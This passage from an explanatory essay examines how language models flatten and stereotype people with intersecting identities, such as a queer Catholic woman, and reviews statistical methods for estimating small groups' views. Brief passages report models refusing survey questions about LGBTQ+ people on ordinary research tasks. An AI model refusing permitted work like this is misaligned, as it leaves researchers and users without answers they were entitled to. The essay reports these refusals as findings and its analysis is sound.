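The profile improved the correlation for five of the seven models, but the answers from those five also placed more than half of the people closer to their groups than they really were. To test whether the groups mattered, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. The real labels produced significantly more homogenization than the shuffled ones for all five models and all six attributes. For GPT-5.1, the profile raised the correlation by only 0.029, but in 81% of cases the model's answers were closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers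 were.

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, by which they mean applying a group's typical traits to an individual, intentionally or not. However, a good guess based on little information would also produce a high rate. Someone who knows only a stranger's age and education can at best predict roughly what such people usually say, and that prediction will nearly always be closer to the group's centre than the stranger is. The measure shows that the profiles contain too little information to identify what a person thinks, but it doesn't show that a model could have used them better.

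When the researchers replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments, homogenization fell in every model (last column of the table), and Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversations preserve more of a person's individuality. This is doubtful, because GPT-5 played the users from the same demographic profiles, so the conversations held no information about what the real respondents believed. For four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, the answers also fitted the real person less well than when the model had no information. A model can therefore move away from a group's centre without getting closer to the individual. Three of four models showed a similar movement on 80 real conversations from PRISM, but that test measured only the distance from the group, not whether the answers suited the user.

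Conversations may still be the better source, since a queer Catholic woman who has mentioned her girlfriend has told the model something that "Catholic" leaves out. Zhong and colleagues did not include religion or gender as attributes, and they calculated homogenization for one attribute at a time.

### Subgroups that fit the label best

When a model plays a generic member of a culture, its answers resemble those of some members more than others. Yao and colleagues asked language models to answer as people from each of the four Asian cultures and compared these answers with their participants' answers. In most cultures, the simulated answers were closer to those of adults aged 18 to 44 than to those of adults aged 45 and over. In Singapore, they were closer to the answers of Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to those of smaller ethnic groups, such as Eurasians. Adding demographic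 details to the prompt improved the overall match, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

The ethnic comparison needs some caution because a small ethnic group's average may come from only a few people, as the researchers recruited somewhat more than 150 people per culture. Chance errors tend to move such an average further from any model's answers, even when the model fits the group as well as it fits the others.

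Another comparison in the same study may matter more for people who dissent from their community. Participants gave both their own views and the views they believed their community expected. In nearly all the cultures, the simulated people's answers were closer to the expected views than to the personal ones. A queer Catholic, for example, might want something different from what she thinks her parish expects. A model that answers as "a Catholic" would then tend to give her the answer she thinks the parish expects, which she already knows.

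In the European study, the models received no label at all, so its results describe their default answers. The widest gaps that Wightman and colleagues found within several characteristics were:

| Groups compared (higher agreement first) | Gap in agreement score |
|---|---|
| Western and non-Western migrant background | 0.007 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
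| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |

Muslims agreed with the models least of all the social groups, scoring 0.035 below average. They scored 0.051 below Protestants, a consistent but modest gap equivalent to about half a point per question on a scale from 0 to 10. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority also scored below average, by 0.010.

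Wightman and colleagues think religious people may score lower because of traditional views, since several questions concern gender equality and gay rights. One asks whether same-sex couples should have the same right to adopt as straight couples, and most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. If this explanation is correct, a queer Muslim who supports adoption by same-sex couples might agree with the models on those questions more than most Muslims do, and the average for Muslims would be a poor guide to her score.

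The researchers also tested whether combinations of characteristics mattered. They predicted each person's agreement score with a linear model, which adds up separate effects, and with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that can find any combination. The trees did little better for nine of the ten models. Wightman and colleagues conclude that there do not seem to be large intersectional groups whose agreement can't be explained by adding up separate effects.

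This comparison could easily miss a large difference in a small group. If a group makes up 0.5% of respondents and its members' scores lie one standard deviation from the additive prediction, capturing that difference would explain only about half a percent of the variation across all respondents. The 15 characteristics also did not include sexual orientation. The finding is good evidence that additive predictions work for most Europeans on most of these questions, but it provides little evidence about queer Muslims.

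### Questions about LGBTQ+ people

An older study, *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the wedding example. In February 2024, the researchers tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. They wrote eight hostile first-person statements, five that being gay is abnormal, wrong, immoral, a sin or impossible to justify, and three that gay people should not have equal rights, marry or adopt children. They sent each statement alone and then with each of four introductions, in which the user claimed to live in Russia, live in Saudi Arabia, be an Orthodox Christian or be a conservative Muslim. They collected 800 responses to the resulting 40 prompts.

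Vicsek and colleagues classified a reply as taking a human rights approach if it supported LGBTQ+ people by appealing to rights, dignity or the harm of discrimination. They classified it as culturally relativist if it stressed that opinions vary with religion and culture and asked people to respect the differences. ChatGPT 3.5 leaned towards relativism, while Bard stressed human rights and gave LGBTQ+ people more support. Both systems' replies changed significantly when the user supplied a country or a religion. The researchers conclude that AI systems may adjust how much support they express for LGBTQ+ people, and in what form, based on information about the user's background.

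These results come from two early chatbots, and current systems may behave differently, but the argument Vicsek and colleagues draw from them does not depend on the models tested. Calls for culturally sensitive AI often use harmless examples, such as tipping or the usual time for dinner. On gay rights, however, a model that adapts to the majority view in a country where most people are hostile to homosexuality adopts a view hostile to the gay people who live there. Vicsek and colleagues therefore argue that developers who make models more culturally diverse should ground that work in human rights. They also object that relativism tends to portray a culture as unanimous, when coercion and propaganda may have helped produce the apparent agreement.

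The users in this study all expressed hostility to gay people, so the replies don't show how either chatbot would have treated a gay Muslim asking for advice. No prompt in the study combined a country with a religion. The newer studies give models longer profiles, but they mostly report results by country or by one attribute at a time, and none of them tests a user who belongs to two groups that call for different answers.

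*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The models refused questions about LGBTQ+ people more often than those on any other topic, 42% of the time. When a model did answer, the researchers scored it by how close it came to the country's average answer. A model that never refused and scored perfectly would therefore give the average national opinion about gay people, and gay people's own views contribute very little to that average.

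## Does naming several identities at once solve the problem?

If "Catholic" is too broad a label, a developer can write a persona prompt that tells the model to answer as a queer Catholic woman. This takes almost no effort and gives the model information that a single label leaves out, but it doesn't involve consulting any more people.

### A test on 98 subgroups in Singapore

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested whether models can predict the views of people with two stated identities. They used the World Values Survey's Singapore sample, in which 2,012 people answered 214 usable questions. They grouped respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, using at most two attributes at a time, and dropped every subgroup with fewer than 30 people, which left 98. A prompt told the model to respond as "a typical Singaporean" with the stated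 identities, and a response was correct if it matched the subgroup's most common answer.

GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model, gave the modal answer 57.4% of the time, while seven smaller open models averaged 45.0%. Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models on the modal answers of 50 subgroups, each defined by a single attribute or by sex and one other attribute. They tested the models on the other 48 subgroups, which paired age with religion, age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with religion. Average accuracy on these unseen combinations rose by 17.4 percentage points, to 62.4%. The best model, Sailor2-8B, built for South-East Asian languages, improved from 35.6% to 72.0%.

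Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine the parts of a persona, so developers may not need preference data for every intersection. If so, a developer could train a model on data from Catholics and from queer people, and it would also represent queer Catholics. The test is weaker evidence for this than it appears, partly because it used new subgroups but the same questions. During training, the models saw 50 subgroups' answers to all 214 questions. On 49 of those, every subgroup had the same modal answer. A model could therefore improve a great deal by learning what Singaporeans usually say and ignoring the persona. Tan and colleagues compare the fine-tuned models with untrained ones, but a comparison with a model that always gives the national modal answer would settle whether the fine-tuned models use the persona.

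Many of the unseen subgroups were also nearly identical to groups in the training data. The next table uses the survey's counts for the eight combinations of ethnicity and religion in the test.

| Test subgroup | People | Closest group in training | People | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Buddhists | 517 | Buddhists | 525 | 98% |
| Indian Hindus | 109 | Hindus | 111 | 98% |
| Chinese, other religion | 149 | Other religion | 154 | 97% |
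| Malay Muslims | 227 | Malays | 236 | 96% |
| Chinese, no religion | 451 | No religion | 472 | 96% |
| Chinese Protestants | 328 | Protestants | 347 | 95% |
| Chinese Catholics | 95 | Catholics | 126 | 75% |
| Indian Muslims | 36 | Indians | 190 | 19% |

A model that has learned how Buddhists answer has already learned how Chinese Buddhists answer. Of the eight subgroups, only Indian Muslims are, like queer Catholics, a minority within both of their groups. Accuracy for them rose from 45.8% to 64.4%, about the same gain as for the other seven. That is encouraging, but this is one subgroup of 36 people, where an eight-point lead for the most common answer amounts to three respondents. Tan and colleagues found that small subgroups did not have narrower leads, though the same lead is much less secure with 36 people than with 500. Gains were similar for the pairs that included age, where fewer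 test groups had a near-duplicate in training.

The gains mostly disappeared when the models wrote answers instead of picking a number. Tan and colleagues asked for conversational answers to the same questions and had another model judge them against GPT-4.1's. Fine-tuning raised the share of comparisons won on values by 2.2 percentage points and the share won overall by 1.1. People who ask an assistant for advice want a written answer, so this result is more relevant to the wedding example.

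### Who gained from the training

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted the answers of young, male, Chinese and Christian personas best, and those of Malay, Indian and older personas worst. Tan and colleagues measured the gap as the difference between the best and worst subgroups' scores, divided by the larger of the two. After fine-tuning, the gap in accuracy shrank from 0.240 to 0.179. They also scored how far each answer was from the correct one on the question's scale, since answering 9 when a group says 2 is a worse mistake than answering 3. By this measure, the gap widened by 0.056, and they warn that average gains can hide growing inequality.

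Their measure is relative, though, so it can show a wider gap even when everyone's errors shrink. Averaged over the seven models, the errors for combinations of age and ethnicity originally ranged from 0.232 for the best-served subgroup to 0.313 for the worst, as a fraction of the scale. After fine-tuning, they ranged from 0.145 to 0.215. The worst-served subgroup's error went from about 35% larger than the best-served one's to 48% larger, but the difference between them fell from 0.081 to 0.070. Both changes also occurred for the other two kinds of pair. Training improved the predictions for every subgroup but left the disadvantaged ones proportionally further behind. Malays aged 55 to 64 had the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, and they gained the least.

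Narrower labels also repeat the problem of modal answers within smaller groups. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their targets "may silence minority viewpoints within subgroups". When a survey question asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, one of the models refused to answer for all 98 personas before fine-tuning. Afterwards it stopped refusing, having learned to give the most common answer in each subgroup, such as Malay women. No subgroup was defined by sexual orientation, so a queer Malay woman is still represented by the most common answer among Malay women.

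The minimum of 30 people per group already excludes many pairs of attributes, and adding a third attribute would have put more groups below it. For example, splitting the 36 Indian Muslims by sex would leave at least one group with fewer than 30 people.

### Building a population out of combinations

Demographic Pluralism, the method that Wu and colleagues developed at Amazon, goes further by combining up to five attributes. It is designed to estimate how a country's people would answer a survey question when no survey exists, and it works in five steps:

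1. A language model chooses the attributes. Age and gender always count, and the model adds education, religion or ethnicity if they seem relevant to the question.
2. The method lists every combination of those attributes, such as Christian women aged 65 or over with a degree. It gives each one a weight by multiplying the national shares of its attributes.
3. It removes combinations with a weight of zero, and a language model then removes those it considers implausible. The method rescales the remaining weights to add up to 100%.
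4. For each remaining group, a model writes a short biography of a typical member, then one to three different perspectives that such a person might hold.
5. A model answers the question from each perspective, giving a probability for every option. The method averages these within each group and then across groups.

The fourth step addresses flattening directly, because a group no longer has a single view. The second and third steps determine which groups exist, so they matter most for intersections.

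### How multiplication misstates an overlap

Multiplying shares is correct only if the attributes are unrelated. Wu and colleagues say that the product "does not recover exact intersectional prevalence", and they use it because only the separate totals are available in a common form across countries. The Singapore survey shows how large the error can be. It includes 1,549 Chinese respondents and 275 Muslims among its 2,012 people, so multiplication predicts

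(1,549 / 2,012) × (275 / 2,012) × 2,012 ≈ 212 Chinese Muslims

The survey has eight.

| Group | Predicted by multiplying | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Muslims | 212 | 8 |
| Malay Muslims | 32 | 227 |
| Indian Hindus | 10 | 109 |
| Indian Muslims | 26 | 36 |

Filtering out unlikely combinations can make the estimate worse. Suppose a developer applied the method to these totals and the language model reasonably removed only Chinese Muslims. Multiplication had put more than three-quarters of all Muslims in that group. Rescaling would spread their weight over every remaining group in proportion to size, instead of moving it to Malay Muslims, where it belongs. The estimated Muslim share of the population would fall from 13.7% to 3.5%. A cross-table of ethnicity and religion would avoid the problem, and many censuses publish one.

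### What the filter removes

Across all the countries and questions Wu and colleagues tested, the first filtering step left about 1.78 million combinations with a weight above zero. The language model then removed nearly half of them, leaving about 918,000. Wu and colleagues prompted it to judge whether a combination is "likely to exist in the real population" and whether it represents a "realistic segment", which are different questions. Nearly every combination of age, education and religion exists somewhere in a country of ten million people, but a model may answer no because a combination is uncommon or doesn't match its stereotype of the group. Wu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that the filter "can exclude valid minority intersections".

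One of the paper's own examples appears to erase some groups even though it combines several identities. For a question put to Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union, the method combined age, gender, education and religion, and kept 29 groups. The four Muslim groups include only people under 65 without a university-level education, while Christians and people with no religion appear at every age and level of education. Zero weights can't explain the missing Muslims, because the method calculates each group's weight by multiplying shares, and it uses the same shares of graduates and older people for every religion. The language model must therefore have rated Muslim graduates and Muslim pensioners implausible, though Belgium has both.

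Filtering cuts Muslims' weighted share of the population from about 5.9% to about 2.5%. Rarity alone doesn't explain the removals, because the filter kept another group with a weight of only 0.015%. The filter removed Muslims who don't fit a common picture of Belgian Muslims as young and poorly educated, so those who remain look more like that picture.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving every group equal weight. This would give the four Muslim groups 14% of the Belgian estimate, more than twice their share of the population, but it would not bring back any of the people the filter removed, because it reweights only the groups still on the list.

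### How accurate the combinations are

Wu and colleagues measured error as the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers, where 0 means they are identical. Using a small open model on questions from two large international surveys, they report an error of 0.2106 for whole countries and 0.2671 for subgroups. The subgroup error is about a quarter higher because errors in different groups partly cancel out when the method combines them. Some of the difference is probably noise in the survey data, since a group defined by four or five attributes may contain only a few respondents.

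The subgroup test could cover only groups that the filter had kept, and only about 79% of those, because 17 countries had no public data on individual respondents. If the method never generated a group for Muslim graduates in Belgium, for example, the test cannot measure the error for them.

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The next table gives the results for the same model on the full set of questions, with groups weighted equally.

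| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.268 |
| All five attributes for every question | 0.280 |
| Several perspectives, no demographic groups | 0.306 |
| Demographic groups, one perspective each | 0.385 |
| Country name only | 0.391 |

When each group had only one perspective, naming several identities reduced this model's error only from 0.391 to 0.385. Error for the three other models fell by between 0.01 and 0.08. Asking for several perspectives without mentioning demographics helped this model far more. Combining the two approaches worked best, so the groups do contribute, but mainly by giving the model a starting point for varied opinions. Using all five attributes was worse than choosing the relevant ones, and much worse on a subset of questions about health and the environment (an error of 0.353 against 0.255).

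A further experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that a national score depends little on small groups. When they kept only the perspectives with the largest weights, the top five, out of an average of 88, were enough to beat an earlier method in most settings, and accuracy generally levelled off at 20 to 30. A developer who wanted to cut costs would therefore have good reason to keep only that many, and the small intersections would be dropped first.

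Groups with larger weights tended to have larger errors, especially in poorer countries. This is some evidence that the method is not less accurate for small intersections once it includes them, but the weights come from multiplying separate shares and may be far from the groups' real sizes.

### Whose description of the group?

Surveys with fixed options can show whether a persona picks the right option, but not whether it sounds like a member of the group or like an outsider's idea of one. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) examined this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, with 3,200 participants and 16 identities in the United States, four of which were intersections of race and gender, such as Black women. Participants wrote free answers to questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America and what they thought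 about immigration. The researchers also collected answers from people outside each group who were imitating its members. They then asked four models to answer as each identity, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations.

Several personas resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the answers of its own members. On the question about life in America, the researchers made 24 comparisons for each identity, one for each combination of four models and six measures of similarity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision, and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see crowds at the border.

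Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data. People seldom state their identity when they write online, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears largely in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. Black women and Black men were not among the personas that most consistently resembled imitations, and the effect nearly vanished when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic. Still, the explanation gives some reason to expect trouble with longer labels. A queer Catholic woman may never call herself one in her own posts, though a commentator writing about her probably would.

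Replacing the label with a name helped somewhat. Using a name distinctively common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of "Black man" usually moved the answers closer to those of Black participants. The same happened for Black women, but the change helped less for White men and women. Names can indicate race and gender, but no name would indicate that a woman is queer, and few would indicate that she is devout.

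Nearly every model and persona also gave less varied answers than the people it was meant to represent. For each question, the researchers collected 100 answers per persona and sorted them into five categories. Answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not fix this. GPT-4's answers became nonsensical before they became as varied as people's, except on a measure that counted unusual words. On the question about being non-binary, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns, while one participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

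These models date from 2023, and newer ones may write better imitations. Wang and colleagues argue that the limitations will persist as long as developers train models to predict typical online text, but training on data that records who wrote each answer could change the result. At least one of these limitations, flattening, has also appeared in more recent work, including in the fine-tuned models whose answers hardly varied between countries.

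An evaluator can also mistake flattening for success. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to rate how unsafe 43,050 prompts were, given details such as gender, ethnicity, age and education together. The study collected no new human ratings. The models' ratings had a low "demographic sensitivity" of 0.12, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness. But people from different groups do rate safety differently, as the DICES ratings showed. A model that ignored the demographic details would have the lowest sensitivity, so without human ratings from each combination of identities, we can't tell from a low score whether a model is fair or has flattened everybody.

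### Stereotypes that grow with the label

Naming more identities can also make a model's answer more stereotyped. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to suggest jobs for people described by race, sexuality, religion and gender, using every combination of the values they chose. Annotators judged 11,964 responses, with one annotator per response. They marked a response as biased if the job corresponded to part of the person's identity, or if it was a generic "diversity" job such as inclusion consultant. Both kinds of response became more common as the prompt named more identities.

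The paper's appendix lists five randomly chosen suggestions for each combination, so a reader can see what happens when two labels meet.

| Persona | Jobs suggested |
|---|---|
| Muslim woman | any profession she chooses; writer; social worker; doctor (twice) |
| Gay woman | diversity consultant; fashion designer; social media manager; organizer of pride events; human rights advocate |
| Gay Muslim woman | LGBTQ+ advocate or diversity trainer; diversity consultant; social worker for marginalized people; advocate for LGBTQ+ Muslims; campaigner for Muslim women's rights |

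The jobs suggested for a Muslim woman included doctor and writer, but every job suggested for a gay Muslim woman was about being gay, being Muslim or being disadvantaged. Five responses are a small sample, and the pattern is uneven. The suggestions for a gay Muslim man included freelance writer and social media manager, and those for a Muslim trans woman were mostly ordinary office and design jobs. "Black bisexual Jewish trans woman" and "Black gay Muslim trans woman" were among the combinations with the most stereotypes per response.

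Kotek and colleagues call the increase in diversity jobs a strong signal of intersectional bias, but it could also come from adding up the separate effects of each label. About 24% of all responses gave a diversity job. The rate was about 17 points higher for Black personas, 10 for gay personas, 5 for Muslim personas and 11 for trans women. Adding these shifts predicts that a Black gay Muslim trans woman would get a diversity job about two-thirds of the time, even if the labels did not interact. Kotek and colleagues don't compare the combinations with such a prediction. Rahul and colleagues' audit did, and it found few interactions, the largest between gender identity and sexual orientation. So when a model describes someone with several identities, it seems mostly to add together its associations with each label, and the clearest exceptions involve queer people.

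Kotek and colleagues studied one model from 2023, and developers have changed how models respond to such prompts since then. The prompts also contained only identities, so the model had little else to base a suggestion on. Some of the researchers thought the model should have asked about the person's interests.

### What a longer label gains

Naming several identities corrects one form of erasure. A model told that the user is both Catholic and queer has a reason not to assume she is straight, and is less likely to treat her girlfriend as an unexpected complication. The Singapore results suggest that training can improve a model's predictions of what people with two stated attributes usually say, at least where those attributes usually occur together. Demographic Pluralism estimates national opinion better than a prompt that names only the country.

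But naming several identities at once may lead the assistant to stereotype the woman it had overlooked. Suppose the assistant, told that she is a queer Catholic woman, suggests that she use the wedding to start a conversation about inclusion in the parish and recommends a support group for LGBTQ+ Catholics. It has acknowledged both identities but still has not told her how to sit through a family wedding with her girlfriend without upsetting the priest. This is the same mistake as suggesting only advocacy jobs for a gay Muslim woman. In some ways it is harder to notice than the advice to come alone, because an answer that mentions both her faith and her sexuality looks as if it were based on what women like her had said.

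The harm depends on whether a real member of the group can correct the answer. A user can say that the advice is no use and add details about her parish and her girlfriend. Details about people's lives can also replace demographic labels when the aim is only to generate a wide range of answers. In most of the models Wang and colleagues tested, personas described by details such as their pets and favourite meals produced at least as much variety as personas labelled by race or gender.

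When an institution uses personas to estimate public opinion, nobody from the group is there to object to a wrong answer. In one respect, a wrong answer from a simulated queer Catholic is therefore worse than missing data, which at least shows that someone still needs to ask. Wu and colleagues say their method should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected, especially on policy and health. That advice is hardest to follow for the smallest intersectional groups, where surveys are most expensive and generated answers most tempting.

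## Can statistical methods recover small groups from little data?

Political scientists and health researchers often need to know what a small group thinks when their survey includes only a few of its members, so they have developed methods that combine those few people's answers with information from larger groups. Unlike generated personas, these methods start from what real people said, but they still rely on assumptions to fill the gaps.

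### Partial pooling

Suppose a survey includes only five queer religious women, and four of them choose reply B, which takes both their faith and their relationships seriously. Their answers suggest that 80% of such women want B, but five people are too few to establish that. The additive prediction was 8% in the invented example. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two figures:

estimate = *w* × (cell's own mean) + (1 − *w*) × (additive prediction)

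*w* = *n* / (*n* + *s*²/*t*²)

Here *n* is the number of people in the cell, *s*² is the variance of individual answers within cells, and *t*² is the variance of the interaction effects across all cells. For a yes-or-no question that splits evenly, *s*² is 0.25. If *t*² is 0.01, a typical interaction is about 10 points and *s*²/*t*² is 25, so a cell of 25 people gets half its estimate from its own members. The next table assumes that 80% of the cell choose B, whatever its size. The typical errors are averages over all the cells in the survey.

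| People in the cell | *w* | Estimated share choosing B | Typical error, own answers only | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 20% | 22 points | 9 points |
| 25 | 0.5 | 44% | 10 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.8 | 66% | 5 points | 4.5 points |

Partial pooling is a reasonable choice for the average cell. But the additive prediction, which is based on the separate groups, has a typical error of 10 points on its own, so with five people in a cell the method does little better than ignoring their answers. If 80% of queer religious women want B, the estimate of 20% is 60 points too low. Partial pooling moves estimates for the smallest intersections almost all the way to the additive predictions, so finding that the two are close is very little evidence that the predictions are right.

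The result also depends on *t*², which analysts have to estimate. They often measure how much the cells' means vary around their additive predictions, subtract the variation expected from chance, and set the estimate to zero if the result is negative. With 30 cells of five people each, chance produces five times as much variance as interactions of 10 points do. The estimate of *t*² would then be zero about 30% of the time, which makes *w* zero for every cell and removes all the interactions.

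The formula also applies one value of *t*² to every combination. If religion and sexuality interact much more than, say, age and gender do, the formula still shrinks their interaction as if it were typical. An analyst can estimate a separate *t*² for each pair of attributes, but would then have only a few cells for each estimate. Multilevel models, like those that Homan and colleagues fitted to the DICES safety ratings, pool in this way and share these limits.

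*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied partial pooling to individual raters in PRISM. Raj took a reward model trained on everyone's choices and, for each of 1,394 participants, fitted a line to predict that person's ratings out of 100 from the model's scores. Each line was then moved towards the average line, and moved further for people who had given fewer ratings. This reduced the typical error in predicting new ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3, while individual lines without pooling reduced it by 7.0%.

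However, the model picked the response that a person preferred 68.3% of the time before and after applying each person's line, because an upward-sloping line can't change which of two responses scores higher. The method can learn how generously a person rates, but not that a queer religious woman prefers B when the model scores A higher. Raj also checked whether six traits, including age, gender and politics, explained the differences between people's lines. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant link was between gender and people's baseline ratings, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation in those ratings.

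### Post-stratification

Partial pooling produces an estimate for each cell, but a developer may want a figure for a group that spans many cells, such as queer Catholic women of all ages. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) adds up the cells in the right proportions. Political scientists use it to estimate opinion in American states or British constituencies from national polls. As Marbach (2026) explains in *Bounding MrP*, they first fit a multilevel model that predicts opinion in each cell, then weight the predictions by the cells' real shares of the population:

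group's opinion = sum over cells of (cell's share of the group) × (cell's predicted opinion)

Suppose 85% of queer Catholic women under 35 want B, compared with 45% of older ones. If 80% of those who answer a survey are under 35, the raw figure is 77%. If 40% of all queer Catholic women are under 35, weighting the answers to match gives 61%. The correction changes how much each age group counts, but adds no information about what either group wants.

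It also requires joint population counts, in this case the number of women with each combination of age, religion and sexuality. Marbach notes that privacy rules usually limit census tables for small areas to a few variables each. Counts by both sexuality and religion are even rarer. The American census asks about neither, and the 2021 census of England and Wales asked about both but let people decline to answer.

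Whether the missing counts matter depends on whether there are interactions. Suppose the share of women who choose B is *a* for secular straight women, with shifts of *b* for being religious, *c* for being queer and a further *d* for being both. The share among all women is

*a* + *b* × (share religious) + *c* × (share queer) + *d* × (share both)

If *d* is zero, the overlap drops out of the calculation, and the separate totals are enough. Marbach credits the general version of this result to Ornstein. In the wedding example, *d* is 72 points. If 60% of women are religious and 5% are queer, the overlap is between 0% and 5% of women, so not knowing it makes the national figure uncertain by at most 3.6 points. But the figure for queer women could be anywhere from 18%, if they are all secular, to 80%, if they are all religious.

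Marbach proposes reporting the whole range of estimates that fit the known totals. In four Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow compared with the differences between the 26 cantons, even though the census did not record which party people supported. They were narrow partly because the model had no interactions between party and the census variables. Adding these interactions widened the ranges substantially.

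Researchers who want a single figure have to estimate the missing counts. The simplest way is to multiply the separate shares, but this produces errors. For the Singapore survey, it predicted 212 Chinese Muslims, when there were eight. Raking is usually better. It starts from a survey that recorded all the attributes together and rescales its table until the totals match the population's.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 women has 10 who are religious and queer, 390 religious and straight, 60 secular and queer, and 540 secular and straight. If 60% of women in the population are religious and 5% are queer, raking estimates that 1.4% are both, compared with 3% from multiplying the two percentages. But if 10 of the religious women recorded as straight had concealed their sexuality, the correct figure would be 2.1%. *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification* (Li and Si, 2022) describes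 a related method that estimates the missing counts as part of the same analysis, but it also relies on the sample to estimate how the attributes are related.

Petrova and colleagues used MRP to rank AI models, weighting their results to match British and American census data. They estimated a general score for each model, with separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics but none for combinations of these. Any estimate for young Black conservatives would therefore add the three adjustments to the general score, however many people from that group took part.

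### Multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, events that it considers 70% likely should occur 70% of the time. A predictor can meet this standard overall while its predictions are too high for one group and too low for another. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, requires calibration within every group in a large collection, such as every combination of up to four attributes. For each group and each predicted value *v*,

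|average outcome among members whose prediction is *v* − *v*| ≤ α

where α is the largest error the developer will accept. The algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value that break this rule, moves those predictions towards the group's real average, and repeats the search. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth overall, so the process eventually ends.

The guarantee covers only groups that make up at least some minimum share γ of the population. Ignoring constants, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that their algorithm needs at most

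log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

labelled examples. Adding groups is cheap, since going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement. Covering smaller groups is expensive, and lowering the minimum share from 10% to 0.5% multiplies it by about 89. They acknowledge that when a dataset has few people from a group, it may be insufficient for "meaningful guarantees".

A more recent analysis, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), gives a much better rate. It proves that the number of examples needed grows roughly with the cube of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, compared with the square for ordinary calibration. However, like Kearns and colleagues' unfairness score, its measure multiplies each group's error by the group's share of the population. If queer Catholic women are 0.5% of people, a predictor could be completely wrong about them and still meet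 a target of one point. Guaranteeing an error below 10 points within that group would require a target of 0.05 points, which multiplies the worst-case sample by about 8,000.

A preference model would predict the probability that a rater picks response B over response A. If 20% of straight religious women and 80% of queer religious women prefer B, any single prediction will be off by at least 30 points for at least one group. A standard reward model takes no information about the rater, so it can't be multicalibrated across groups that disagree. The developer would have to give the model the rater's attributes so that it could predict what each group prefers. A model calibrated for queer religious women as a whole could still predict the same thing for all of them. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) call this "algorithmic stereotyping" in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*. Preventing it requires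 calibration within still smaller groups.

The nearest published attempt appears to be *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which corrects a language model that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. It groups comparisons by properties of the answers, such as which one comes first or is longer, rather than by rater. Across five preference datasets, the correction cut the median error by 64% for groups based on answer order and 60% for groups based on length. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

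The correction worked without labels for these groups because it could detect many of the errors from the text, but adding labels reduced the errors further. Errors were largest in the smallest dataset. For groups defined by order, the remaining error was about 13% with 709 comparisons and 3% with 73,900. A model that predicts the choices of queer religious women would be harder to correct, because datasets seldom label these women and include very few of them.

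If a dataset lacks a label, a developer could use a proxy, a guess based on other information. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows how to use the errors in the proxy groups to calculate a worst-case limit on the errors in the real groups. Using a proxy for sexuality would mean building a system that guesses who is queer, which could expose the people it is supposed to help.

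Computing power is not the main obstacle. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that Meta uses a multicalibration method in hundreds of production models.

### Oversampling with weights

All these methods work better with more people from the intersection. Earlier, detecting a 10-point interaction between being queer and being Catholic took about 26,000 randomly chosen women, or about 3,100 if the four combinations were equally common. A developer can recruit equal numbers deliberately, with about 780 women in each combination, and use weights to restore their real proportions in any overall figure. Each weight is the combination's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

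| Women | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queer Catholics | 1% | 25% | 0.04 |
| Straight Catholics | 19% | 25% | 0.76 |
| Other queer women | 4% | 25% | 0.16 |
| Other straight women | 76% | 25% | 3.04 |

At PRISM's cost of about £9.90 per participant, the interviews would cost £31,000. If queer Catholics are 1% of women, the developer would also have to screen about 78,000 women with a question or two to find them. Petrova and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour, or 15p a minute, so a one-minute screening would add about £12,000. The total of £43,000 is a sixth of the £257,000 that a random sample would cost. Screening also produces an estimate of the joint share, which is needed for the weights and may not be in the census. If some queer Catholic women concealed their sexuality, the screening would cost more and the estimated share would be too low.

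Weighting makes overall figures less precise because the few people with large weights dominate them. In this design, 3,120 interviews give a national figure about as precise as 1,270 randomly sampled interviews would. That loss matters little if the purpose is to study the intersection.

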